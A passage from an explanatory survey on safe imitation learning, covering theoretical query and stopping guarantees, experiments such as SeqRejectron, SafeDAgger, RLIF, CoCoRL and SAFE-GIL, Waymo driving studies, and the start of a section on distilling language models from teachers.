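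The proof divides the situations, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. With L = 1, 10,000 sections and a million steps, a wrong action has at most a 0.00005 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 0.000025 chance on average. A learner that asks for help 1,000 times has an answer for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

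A learner with a fixed set of recordings and no queries has the same problem, because the recordings amount to a fixed number of answers. The problem is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that queries become rarer. The example has 2^10,000 possible mentors, so with equal starting weights w is 2^−10,000 and the limit on queries is far too high to matter.

Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose policies belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Their algorithm keeps weights on the possible policies and asks the mentor for help at random times to update them. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in any sufficiently similar earlier situation. The random questions keep mistakes infrequent, and the similarity check limits how much harm each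 mistake can do. Both the query rate and the gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe go to zero as T grows.

This bounds the added chance of catastrophe directly, so it is easier to interpret than Theorem 5. It also avoids computing weights over every possible program. But it requires a deterministic mentor and a learner that can recognize unfamiliar situations. The number of queries over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the query rate falls to 10% after a million steps for n = 1, but only after 10^42 steps for n = 10.

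*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn reward in a world without resets. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that ruins its prospects early can't count as successful just by doing as well as possible afterward. The average gap per step and the query rate both go to zero. The algorithm never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, and it can be used here unchanged. In ten dimensions the query rate now falls to 10% after about 10^22 steps, which would take more than 60 trillion years at five decisions a second.

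## Stopping in unfamiliar situations instead of asking

An imitator that can't ask for help can end the run when the plausible policies disagree, but it may stop so often that it is useless. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns a stopping rule from recordings, and proves that the rule seldom stops the imitator in familiar conditions.

Goel and colleagues' learner trains in one environment and works in another, where the same actions can have different results. Suppose the engineers recorded the driver's trips in summer and now want the car to drive in winter. An ordinary clone has to act on an icy road even if the recordings show little about driving on ice. Goel and colleagues' learner may decline to act, so they call their approach selective imitation.

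### Requirements and data

Selective imitation has two requirements, for some small ε that the engineers choose:

- **In the training environment**, the learner stops on at most a share ε of its runs.
- **In the new environment**, its regret before stopping is at most ε. Here the learner's and the expert's costs count only up to the point at which the stopping rule would end the run.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A car can meet the first by never stopping, and it can incur no regret by never leaving the garage.

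The limit on stopping applies to summer driving, even though the car will drive in winter. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain the same choice for programs that classify single examples. No method can promise in general to reject few examples from a new source, because that source may be very different from the old one. If every winter road is icy and no summer road was, the car must either stop on most trips or guess.

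The learner gets two sets of recordings. One contains m trajectories of the expert in the training environment, such as summer driving, with her actions. The other contains n trajectories of the same expert in the new environment, without her actions, such as dashcam footage from winter. The learner uses the winter footage to find out which situations she gets into and whether the policies that fit the summer recordings disagree there. It doesn't try to work out her steering from the footage.

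The basic version assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. A driver who brakes earlier on snow satisfies this assumption as long as the recorded situation includes the snow.

### Policies that check each other

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation:

1. The program keeps every candidate policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions.
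2. It picks any one of them as the base policy, which will do the driving.
3. It uses the recordings without actions to pick a small committee of other surviving policies, called validators.
4. Before each step in operation, it compares the base policy's action with each validator's. The car continues while they all agree and stops at the first disagreement.

Suppose two policies fit the summer recordings equally well, but at the top of a snowy hill one brakes and the other doesn't. The recordings don't show which policy is right, so the car stops at the top. But the car won't stop for an unfamiliar billboard if all the policies drive past it the same way.

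*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea for single predictions, with a program that answers only where a set of classifiers all agree. Goel and colleagues calculate that running this program separately at every step would require data that grows with H², where H is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, that is a factor of a million. SeqRejectron avoids this factor by choosing its validators for whole trajectories.

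If every surviving policy were a validator, the expert's own policy would be among them, so the car would always stop before first doing something she would not. But with hundreds of millions of candidates, at least one would probably disagree with the base policy on almost any trip, even in summer, and stop the car. A small committee of validators causes fewer stops but may not include the expert's policy, so it needs members that usually disagree with the base policy at least as early as the expert's policy would.

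The proof that a small committee can do this relies on symmetry. If we draw 20 validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over the surviving policies, the 21 draws are interchangeable. So on a winter recording, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the base policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 21. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that one random way of choosing committees keeps this chance to at most 1 in 21 against every challenger. The expert's policy is a possible challenger, so on average the committee reacts too late on at most 1 in 21 of the recordings. The required committee size doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of candidates.

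The program finds such committees by simulating a game over many rounds. In each round it draws a committee from the surviving policies and gives more weight to the policies the committee would have missed. Keeping a separate weight for every policy is infeasible when the list is very long, so the experiments only approximate this game.

The engineers can test the stopping rule on the expert's recordings without letting the car drive. The car drives as the expert would until it first chooses a different action, so the chance that it does this before stopping is the same on her trips as on its own. The classical bound for cloning uses the same reasoning.

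### How much data the bounds require

As before, let L be the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. Let δ be the probability that the guarantee fails, C the largest total cost of a trajectory, and η a tolerance for committees that react too late. Leaving out a small term for errors in solving the game, Theorem 1 gives

stopping rate in training ≤ Z/m,

regret before stopping ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

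where Z = (K+1)L + ln(5/δ) and K is the maximum number of validators, log₂(5/δ) times 2/η with both factors rounded up. A smaller η lets fewer mistakes through, but it requires more validators, which increases Z and with it the bound on stopping. The horizon doesn't appear if the policies share parameters across steps, as in the log-loss bound for cloning.

Corollary 1 simplifies this for equal numbers of both kinds of recording. It sets η = √(6kL/n), where k is log₂(5/δ) rounded up, and bounds the regret by 6ηC. For a regret of at most 5% of the maximum cost, with δ = 0.05 and L = 20, k is 7 and

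n = 6 × 7 × 20 × (6/0.05)² ≈ 12.1 million.

The engineers would need about 12 million trajectories of each kind and up to 1,680 validators. At ten minutes a trip, that is about 230 years of continuous driving in summer and another 230 in winter. The corollary is convenient but wasteful, because it also lowers the bound on stopping in training to about 0.6%. Choosing η directly in Theorem 1 so that both bounds are 5% reduces these numbers considerably.

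| Method, with a 5% target, L = 20 and δ = 0.05 | Trajectories with actions | Trajectories without actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, same environment, deterministic expert | 460 | None |
| SeqRejectron, Corollary 1 | 12 million | 12 million |
| SeqRejectron, Theorem 1 tuned directly | 0.3 million | 2.7 million |
| SeqRejectron for random policies, tuned directly | 18 billion | 32 million |

Corollary 1 requires four times as much data each time the target is halved, and no method can avoid this rate in general, even for a single decision. The data requirement becomes impractical for rare disasters. Keeping the chance of an undetected departure from the expert below one in a million requires about 30 quadrillion trajectories of each kind under the corollary.

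These figures also assume that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. Goel and colleagues give another version of the result for when none does. Let Δ be the share of trajectories on which the best candidate departs from the expert at some point. Even with unlimited data, the bound on stopping is 32√Δ and the bound on regret is 25√Δ times the maximum cost. If the best candidate departs on one trip in 100, both bounds exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing. This version also allows the winter footage to come from other drivers, but a single candidate must then be close to the recorded driver in summer and to the others in winter.

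### A budget for random policies

Stopping at the first disagreement is too crude when policies act partly at random. If the base policy turns right at a crossroads 80% of the time and a validator 60% of the time, they differ, but one such difference is hardly a reason to stop. The version for random policies therefore adds up the differences over a run. At each step it measures the squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of action probabilities,

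1 − Σ √(p × q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. The car stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget, θ.

At the crossroads, the distance is 1 − (√0.48 + √0.08), or about 0.024. With a budget of 0.1, the car can pass four such crossroads and stops at the fifth. If the base policy would certainly turn right and a validator would certainly turn left, the distance is 1, so the car stops immediately.

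The choice of policies changes too. The base policy is the one with the lowest log loss on the labeled recordings, and the possible validators are those whose loss is nearly as low. Theorem 2 then gives

stopping rate in training ≤ K × (12/θ + 12) × (L + ln(8/δ))/m,

regret before stopping ≤ C × (√(2θ) + 2η),

provided that there are enough recordings without actions. A tighter budget keeps the learner closer to the expert but makes it stop more often. The labeled data needed for a target ε grows as 1/ε⁴, which explains the 18 billion in the table. The researchers also prove that growth of at least 1/ε³ is unavoidable for methods like theirs, whose base policy is one of the candidates. They leave open which rate is right.

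The budget also makes the method more usable for continuous actions. Two policies almost never choose exactly the same steering angle, so the first-disagreement rule would stop the car immediately. If each policy instead gives a bell curve of angles and the two curves nearly coincide, the distance between them is close to zero.

### Experiments with 30 demonstrations

The theory requires millions of labeled demonstrations, but Goel and colleagues used 30 in each experiment. Their five test environments included a pendulum that the learner must swing upright, the Atari games Freeway and Space Invaders, and BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. For the Atari games and the walker, they were trained under both the original and changed conditions. When the learner stopped, the expert took over and finished the episode.

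In Pendulum, this arrangement closed 99.8% of the gap between a clone that never stops and the expert. It closed 89% in Freeway, and 98%, 61% and 51% in the other three environments. Each result is an average over eight runs of 100 episodes.

A rule that handed control to the expert at the start of every episode would recover 100%, so these shares mean little without the rate of stopping in training. The researchers' budget for that rate was 5%, and in Pendulum the committees stopped in about 2% of training episodes. Stops can be far more common in the new environment, where a single well-chosen validator disagreed with Pendulum's base policy in 96% of episodes. Much of the recovered performance therefore probably came from the expert's own actions after the handoff.

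That 96% also helps explain why 30 demonstrations were enough. The proof has to cover a worst case in which each validator disagrees with the base policy on only a few trajectories, so catching most mistakes takes many validators. In Pendulum, one neural network chosen by the game caught nearly all the mistakes.

But the experiments did not follow the theory exactly. The researchers trained 100 networks as possible validators for Pendulum and for the Atari games. In Pendulum, between 8 and 80 of them per run fitted the demonstrations perfectly, and the learner stopped only after the committee had accumulated several disagreements. In Space Invaders, the researchers trained extra networks to disagree with the base policy on the recordings from the new environment. In six of the eight runs, none of these extra networks fitted the demonstrations well enough for the theorem to apply.

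Choosing validators carefully matters more in some tasks than in others. In Pendulum, 51% to 69% of the gap remained when the program could choose from only one or three random networks, compared with 0.2% when it could choose from all of them. In Freeway, neither the number of networks to choose from nor the size of the committee had an effect beyond random variation. A simple ensemble, in which several networks are trained and the program stops when they disagree, should therefore do about as well in Freeway.

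SeqRejectron helped much less when the change in the environment was mild. It recovered only 11% to 14% of the gap when BipedalWalker's motors ran at 60% of full torque or when there was wind. It recovered nothing after a single shove at the start of an episode, because the later situations looked like those in training and nothing caused the validators to disagree. Across seven Freeway modes with different traffic, the share recovered ranged from 68% to 94% and was lowest in the mode whose traffic speed was closest to training.

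An expert can't always undo the mistakes a learner makes before handing over, and a late handoff can even do harm. In Space Invaders, with an expert that always took its most probable action, handing over late led to worse results than letting the clone play on.

### When stopping is safe

The guarantee covers only regret before the agent stops, so it doesn't count what happens afterward, even a collision with the stopped car. Stopping is safe by itself only if the agent can stop safely wherever the validators might disagree. A robot arm on a workbench can usually freeze without harm, but a walking robot may fall over and an aircraft can't stop in midair.

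Otherwise someone has to take over. Goel and colleagues analyze this case for random policies by letting the expert finish the run and comparing the run's total cost with that of a run she does alone. They prove that the difference, or regret, also becomes small with enough data, so the learner seldom hands over a situation that she can't recover from. In the deterministic case, if the car has done exactly what the expert would have done until it stops, it hands her a situation that she could have reached herself.

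This requires a live expert during use, although she answered no questions during training. She may rarely have to act in familiar conditions, but she must be available on every run. The analysis assumes that she can take over at any step without penalty. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 meters for each second she needs to look up and take the wheel. The learner also learns nothing from the handoff, whereas an imitator that asks for help learns from the answers. The car will stop at the same snowy hill on the next trip unless the engineers add her actions there to the recordings and retrain it.

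A fleet may also need many experts at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes videos of cars at blocked intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Tow truck operators spent hours removing Waymo's cars, and the mayor had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles.

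These taxis don't use SeqRejectron, but any fleet that depends on handoffs could have the same problem. The theory treats runs as independent, whereas a blackout makes the situation unfamiliar for every car in the city at once.

After the outage, Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced updates that would help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Driving on also has risks. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California banned the company's cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one incident, three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101, but there was no collision or injury.

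SeqRejectron could in principle learn to stop before a closure like that, but only if the engineers had recordings of the expert in such conditions. Goel and colleagues' theorem allows the new environment to differ from the old one in any way, but it requires recordings from the new environment. They acknowledge that these may not exist before the system goes into use.

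## Experiments with simulated agents, robots and vehicles

Proofs compare methods by their worst cases, while experiments can show what happens on a particular task when researchers remove or restore one of a learner's resources. Experiments have also shown that a clone can copy the expert's actions for the wrong reason, a fault that is easy to miss in the recordings.

### A clone that waits for the brake light

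In an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), engineers train two clones on recordings of the same driver. Clone A's camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Clone B's camera shows only the road. Both clones fit the recordings well, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so a clone that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake.

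This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Any trace of the previous action can be such a cue. Suppose the driver switches between braking and not braking on one step in 100. A policy that ignores the road and repeats the driver's last action matches the driver on 99% of the recorded steps. When the policy drives, the last action is its own, so a car that sets off without braking never brakes.

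To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input. They used two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, in which the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the clones made almost no errors on held-back recordings. Clones trained without the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone trained with the previous action predicted held-back actions better than the other clone but played worse.

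The same paper cites an earlier driving test in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone given its own recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread).

### Finding the misleading cue

The repair that de Haan and colleagues proposed works as follows:

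1. A network compresses each image into a few dozen numbers, each of which ideally describes one feature of the scene.
2. The program trains a single policy with random subsets of these features hidden, and tells it which ones are hidden. With 30 features, the result is about a billion policies in one network.
3. The program tries out different subsets and settles on the one that seems to contain only the real causes.

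The third step needs information that the recordings lack. One version gets it by running the policies and using only the total reward of each run. The other gets it by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the policies' actions differ most.

Rewards worked better than expert queries. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs with rewards closed most of the gap and identified the right features. GAIL, which trains against a classifier, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired clones matched clones that had never had the cue. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper and took far fewer labels than DAgger, but they didn't work on the Atari games. The researchers suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the score.

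Later methods try to fix this problem without rewards or expert queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses cases where the misleading cue is known to be the previous action, and its method trains without access to the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles unknown cues by starting the expert in randomly chosen states. On the first step, there is no earlier action to affect a cue like the brake light, so the cue is unrelated to the state. For each feature, the program checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. If not, it permanently hides the feature.

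The method was tested on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. A colored square or a moving dot in the corner of the image revealed the expert's last action. The method clearly beat ordinary cloning and did almost as well as clones for which a person had covered the cue by hand. It still fell short of those clones on the arm task, probably because the compression didn't fully separate the dot from the rest of the image.

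With unlimited data, the method provably never hides a feature that the expert uses, but the proof requires demonstrations that start from the full range of possible states. For a car, some demonstrations would have to start in the middle of a skid. Engineers who have only old driving logs can't use the method.

### Whether larger datasets have helped

A misleading cue stays just as predictive when engineers collect more recordings of the same kind. Repeating the driver's last action still matches what she does 99% of the time. A large dataset can help a flexible network learn what happens on the other 1% of steps, which may be why more demonstrations helped in some of the tests above. More varied recordings should help more, because the clone couldn't rely on the brake light if it were broken in some of the cars.

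*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem." Its examples include driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, robot policies that tie actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and models that take instructions in words but hardly react when the words change. Each case has needed its own repair or a return to expert queries, and nobody has shown that a repair for one case works for another. In an extreme case from the paper's own design, a component can fit part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. More data won't remove this copying, because it is the exact solution to the imitation problem.

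These examples show that the problem has persisted as datasets have grown, but they don't show whether it has become rarer. A direct test would be to train the same policy on larger and larger datasets and check each version with the cue removed.

### Handing control to the expert

DAgger avoids many of these errors by labeling the situations the learner gets into, but the expert has to label all of them. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to limit the labeling and the crashes. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. When it predicts such a difference, the expert drives, and only these situations go into the next round of training.

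SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a program with access to the positions of the other cars, whereas the clone had only camera images. SafeDAgger added 70,000 labeled images over three rounds, and DAgger added the same number, picked at random from a much larger set. After the third round, SafeDAgger's clone drove the test tracks perfectly on its own, while DAgger's improved more slowly. Plain cloning still did badly even when trained on more of the expert's own driving.

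The handover was useful even before the extra training. The first clone drove badly alone but perfectly when the second network could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend when they trained the network to predict errors one second ahead, though that still gives a human driver little time to take over. The threshold also covered only steering, so a failure to brake wouldn't have triggered a handover.

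A fixed threshold has a further drawback, according to Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. The same steering error may be harmless on an open road and fatal next to a wall. They train several networks and let the learner act only if it passes two tests:

- **Discrepancy:** the networks' average action is close to the expert's.
- **Doubt:** the networks agree closely with each other.

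The doubt test uses disagreement as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. The researchers tried each test on its own on a simulated pendulum, over 30 repetitions of six training rounds. No run with the doubt test ended in a state from which the expert couldn't recover, but some runs with the discrepancy test did, at both thresholds they tried. The stricter threshold also slowed learning. The networks sometimes agreed with the expert by chance in dangerous states, and the discrepancy test then let them act.

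On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the doubt test also produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. Using both tests was always more cautious than using either one alone. However, the researchers had no measure of safety for this task, so they used the score instead. Their discrepancy test also used the expert's action directly, whereas SafeDAgger has to predict it.

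Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous makes sense if the expert keeps well away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails where the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. For example, on a narrow mountain road that the expert drives every day, the networks may agree perfectly where a small error is fatal. SeqRejectron also relies on disagreement between policies, but it learns its stopping rule from recordings alone.

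### Treating an intervention as a penalty

All of these methods copy what the expert does after taking over, which can teach the wrong behavior. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a clone learns to do the same, when it should learn to slow down earlier.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) learns from when the expert intervenes. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that causes as few interventions as possible. The expert doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as she can tell when it is going badly.

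The researchers compared RLIF with DAgger and with HG-DAgger, a version in which the expert decides when to take over. The tasks were turning a pen with a simulated robot hand and moving two simulated bodies with legs. A score of 100 corresponds to a very good expert. With the weakest experts they tried, the average scores were:

| Task and expert's score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Cloning |
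|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 54 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 | 65 |

Cloning has one score per task, regardless of the intervening expert's level. It beat both forms of DAgger here, which suggests that corrections from a bad expert can be worse than none. With good experts, the gap between RLIF and DAgger was much smaller. On the pen task, with an expert level of about 90, RLIF scored 88 and DAgger scored 78.

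The simulated experts chose their actions with a poor policy, but a separate estimate of future reward determined when they intervened, an advantage that real experts may lack. When the expert's action scored clearly higher than the learner's on this estimate, the expert intervened with a probability of about 95%. The timing of interventions therefore gave the learner information about the true reward. Much of the benefit disappeared when interventions were random, and the benefit also shrank when the researchers made the estimate less accurate.

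They also tested RLIF on a real robot arm, with a person intervening through a 3D mouse. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. So people can time their interventions well enough for RLIF to work, at least when they can easily see what is going wrong.

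RLIF needs no hand-written reward, but it shares one of the problems of rewards. It trains the learner to avoid interventions, which is the same as doing the task well only if the person notices every serious mistake. A car that regularly passes too close to cyclists on the safety driver's blind side gets no penalty for it. Luo and colleagues also concede that online training gives up one of the main advantages of imitation, that a clone can learn without being deployed.

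### Recovering from a broken sensor without an expert

A robot running unattended may have no expert nearby when a sensor fails. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) try to replace the expert with an ensemble of networks, each of which gets a different random subset of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it still work.

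Each network outputs an action and a variance that measures its uncertainty. The program combines the actions one after another, giving more weight to those with low variance. If the first network steers 2 degrees with variance 1 and the second steers 10 degrees with variance 9, the second gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9), and the combined angle is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 degrees. The combined action takes the place of an expert's label. After every step, the program adjusts each network toward the combined action, with the largest adjustments for the most uncertain networks.

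The researchers trained the ensembles on 50 expert trajectories for a simulated four-legged robot, then added a constant error to one joint sensor. Without further learning, every ensemble lost the ability to walk. With learning switched on, the ensembles whose networks each had about 50% or 70% of the sensor readings came close to their original performance over 100 episodes, but an ensemble in which every network had all the readings didn't recover. After a complete sensor failure, recovery was only partial.

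This is good evidence that the restricted inputs matter, but it comes from three training runs per ensemble. The robot also had to keep moving while it relearned how to walk, which may damage a real machine. The consensus helps only if the unaffected networks have enough weight in it. If a fault affects most of the networks and they remain confident, the program will train the rest to make the same mistake. The researchers haven't yet tested the method with faults in several sensors at once or on a physical robot.

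### Inferring safety limits from safe drivers

None of these methods specifies what the learner must avoid. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer such limits from demonstrations by people who pursue different goals under the same rules. Drivers on different routes, for example, all avoid crashes and keep their distance from other cars.

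Their method, CoCoRL, describes each driver by average totals of certain features. Suppose driver A spends six minutes of a trip above the speed limit and two minutes close to another car, while driver B spends two minutes above the limit and six close to another car. Someone who tosses a coin before each trip to decide which driver to imitate averages four minutes of each. Since the rules limit weighted sums of these averages, any limit that both drivers respect also holds for the mixture. CoCoRL therefore accepts any policy whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy among these that best serves a new goal.

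CoCoRL rejects a policy that averages three minutes of each feature, even though that policy looks safer than either driver. The method has no information about which features are bad, so it can't rule out a hidden rule that requires more of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than the one CoCoRL accepts would be safe in every case consistent with the demonstrations.

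The researchers also prove that inverse reinforcement learning can fail in tasks with safety limits. In some of these tasks, the best safe policy has to act partly at random, such as by taking a risky shortcut on only some trips. Whatever reward the method then infers, some policy that is optimal for that reward will break the limits. In the researchers' driving simulation, CoCoRL learned to drive safely, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often didn't.

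CoCoRL's guarantee requires every demonstrator to be safe. One reckless driver enlarges the set of behavior accepted as safe to include everything between her averages and the others'. Engineers also have to estimate these averages from a limited number of trips. With 10 features, 3 limits, 20 drivers, a discount of 1% per step and a 5% chance of error, the theorem requires about 3,500 trips per driver to keep violations below 1% of the largest possible total. That 1% tolerance is workable for time spent above the speed limit, but far too coarse for fatal crashes.

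### Pushing the expert toward danger

Safe demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from dangerous situations. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) collects such examples by disturbing the expert's controls during demonstrations.

Before collecting data, the program uses an approximate model of the robot to calculate how close the robot would come to an obstacle from each state if it steered as well as possible against the worst possible disturbance. During the demonstration, the program adds the disturbance that pushes the robot toward the most dangerous states, with a maximum strength that varies randomly from step to step. The engineers then train an ordinary clone on the expert's own commands, as with random noise injection.

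In simulation, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and its expert was a planning program. The researchers trained ten clones per setting and ran each from 100 starting points. The clones collided on 19% of runs when the disturbance could reach 20% of the robot's maximum turning rate, on 11% when it could reach 40%, and on 7% when it could reach 60%. On runs without collisions, the safer clones scored about 6% worse on the task. Random noise, which had been enough to match DAgger on two simulated bodies, didn't improve safety here, so the direction of the disturbance seems to matter when the dangerous states are few and known. The researchers also tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft and a real quadrotor, and report fewer safety failures, particularly with little data.

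CoCoRL and SAFE-GIL both learn about safety from demonstrations, but they need very different things:

| | CoCoRL | SAFE-GIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | All safe on average, goals may differ | Expert can recover when pushed toward danger |
| Supplied by engineers | Relevant features, a new goal, an environment to practice in | Model of the robot's motion, list of failure states |
| Works with old recordings | Yes | No |
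| Added risk to the expert | None | Yes |

SAFE-GIL is given the failure states in advance, so it learns how to avoid them but not how to identify them. Engineers also can't simply increase the disturbance until the clone is safe, because Ciftci and colleagues note that the expert may fail to recover beyond some point.

### Adding a reward to cloned driving

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Waymo, tested what a simple reward adds to cloning. They used far more data than the studies above, with over 100,000 miles of real driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss in them.

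Their reward contains only two penalties, one for coming within a meter of another road user and one for coming within a meter of the road's edge or leaving the road. Their method, BC-SAC, trains the policy to maximize

total reward + λ × log-probability of the recorded human actions,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. Where there are plenty of recordings, the second term shows the policy how people drive. In situations that the recordings don't cover, the reward takes over.

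They compared it with plain cloning, with an adversarial method (MGAIL) that practices in the simulator but has no hand-written reward, and with reinforcement learning alone. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within the ten seconds. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver. With training on the hardest 10% of segments, the results in percent were:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
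|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98 |
| MGAIL (adds practice) | 4.2 | 2.5 | 97 |
| BC-SAC (adds practice and reward) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71 |

On the hardest segments, practice cut cloning's failures by about a quarter, and practice with a reward cut them by more than half. Across all segments, adding the reward brought no clear gain over practice alone, and the car covered about 10% less distance with it. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of that distance without making safety much worse. Reinforcement learning alone did worst overall and made the car swerve and accelerate abruptly.

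The researchers examined 40 failures of each of the two better methods. MGAIL clipped other objects 16 times to BC-SAC's 8, and left the road 8 times to BC-SAC's 2. But BC-SAC had 7 collisions after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, and MGAIL had none. The reward has no term for lanes, so BC-SAC has to learn about them from imitation, and optimizing the reward may make it depart from what it learned. In 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures, another car hit it. The other road users in the simulator followed their recorded paths and couldn't react when the policy drove differently from the original driver.

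Despite these results, most sensor-to-motion driving systems still learned from human logs in 2026, as *DriveZero* noted.

### What trials can't show about rare accidents

Even the lowest failure rate in that table, 2.5% per ten-second segment, would mean a failure about every seven minutes of driving. Some of those failures come from the simulator, but the rate is still far above the accident rates that matter on public roads.

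Trials without any failures are also weak evidence of safety. If n independent runs end without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. The doubt test's 180 pendulum runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1.7%, even if we treat them all as independent. To show that a car has at most one fatal crash in a million trips, engineers would need three million trips without a fatal crash. At ten minutes each, that is 57 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 100 cars could do it in about seven months, but the engineers would have to start again after every significant change to the policy.

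Testing only on difficult cases saves time if engineers know which cases are difficult. Lu and colleagues' ranking identified segments that were hard for Waymo's planning software, and cloning failed more often on them. But BC-SAC failed on 2.6% of the hardest segments and 2.8% of all segments. The difference is within the margin of error, and the two test sets came from different recordings, but the ranking didn't show where BC-SAC was most likely to fail.

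Having an expert ready to take over makes trials safer, but when a safety driver grabs the wheel, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. Counting every intervention as a crash greatly overstates the policy's danger, and counting none greatly understates it. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks in which failure does no harm, such as fitting a peg into a hole, but they learn little from these tasks about how a policy behaves when a mistake could kill someone.

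## Experiments on copying AI demonstrators

Many of the simulated experiments used neural networks as experts, mostly as convenient stand-ins for people. With language models, engineers often want to copy the AI expert itself, because a small model that can do a large one's job costs less to run. They call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

Unlike a human expert, an AI teacher can cheaply answer millions of queries and give its probability for every possible next token. But it may have unnoticed flaws, and a student that copies it well may copy those too.

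### Training on recorded answers

The simplest way to copy a teacher is behavior cloning. The teacher writes answers to prompts such as math problems, including its reasoning, and the student learns to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens has a horizon of 10,000. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn to match all of them at each position instead of learning only from the token the teacher picked.

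Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) warns that errors compound here too, especially in long answers.

### Scoring the student's own answers

On-policy distillation trains the student on text that it wrote itself:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point.
3. The program assigns each token the loss ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).
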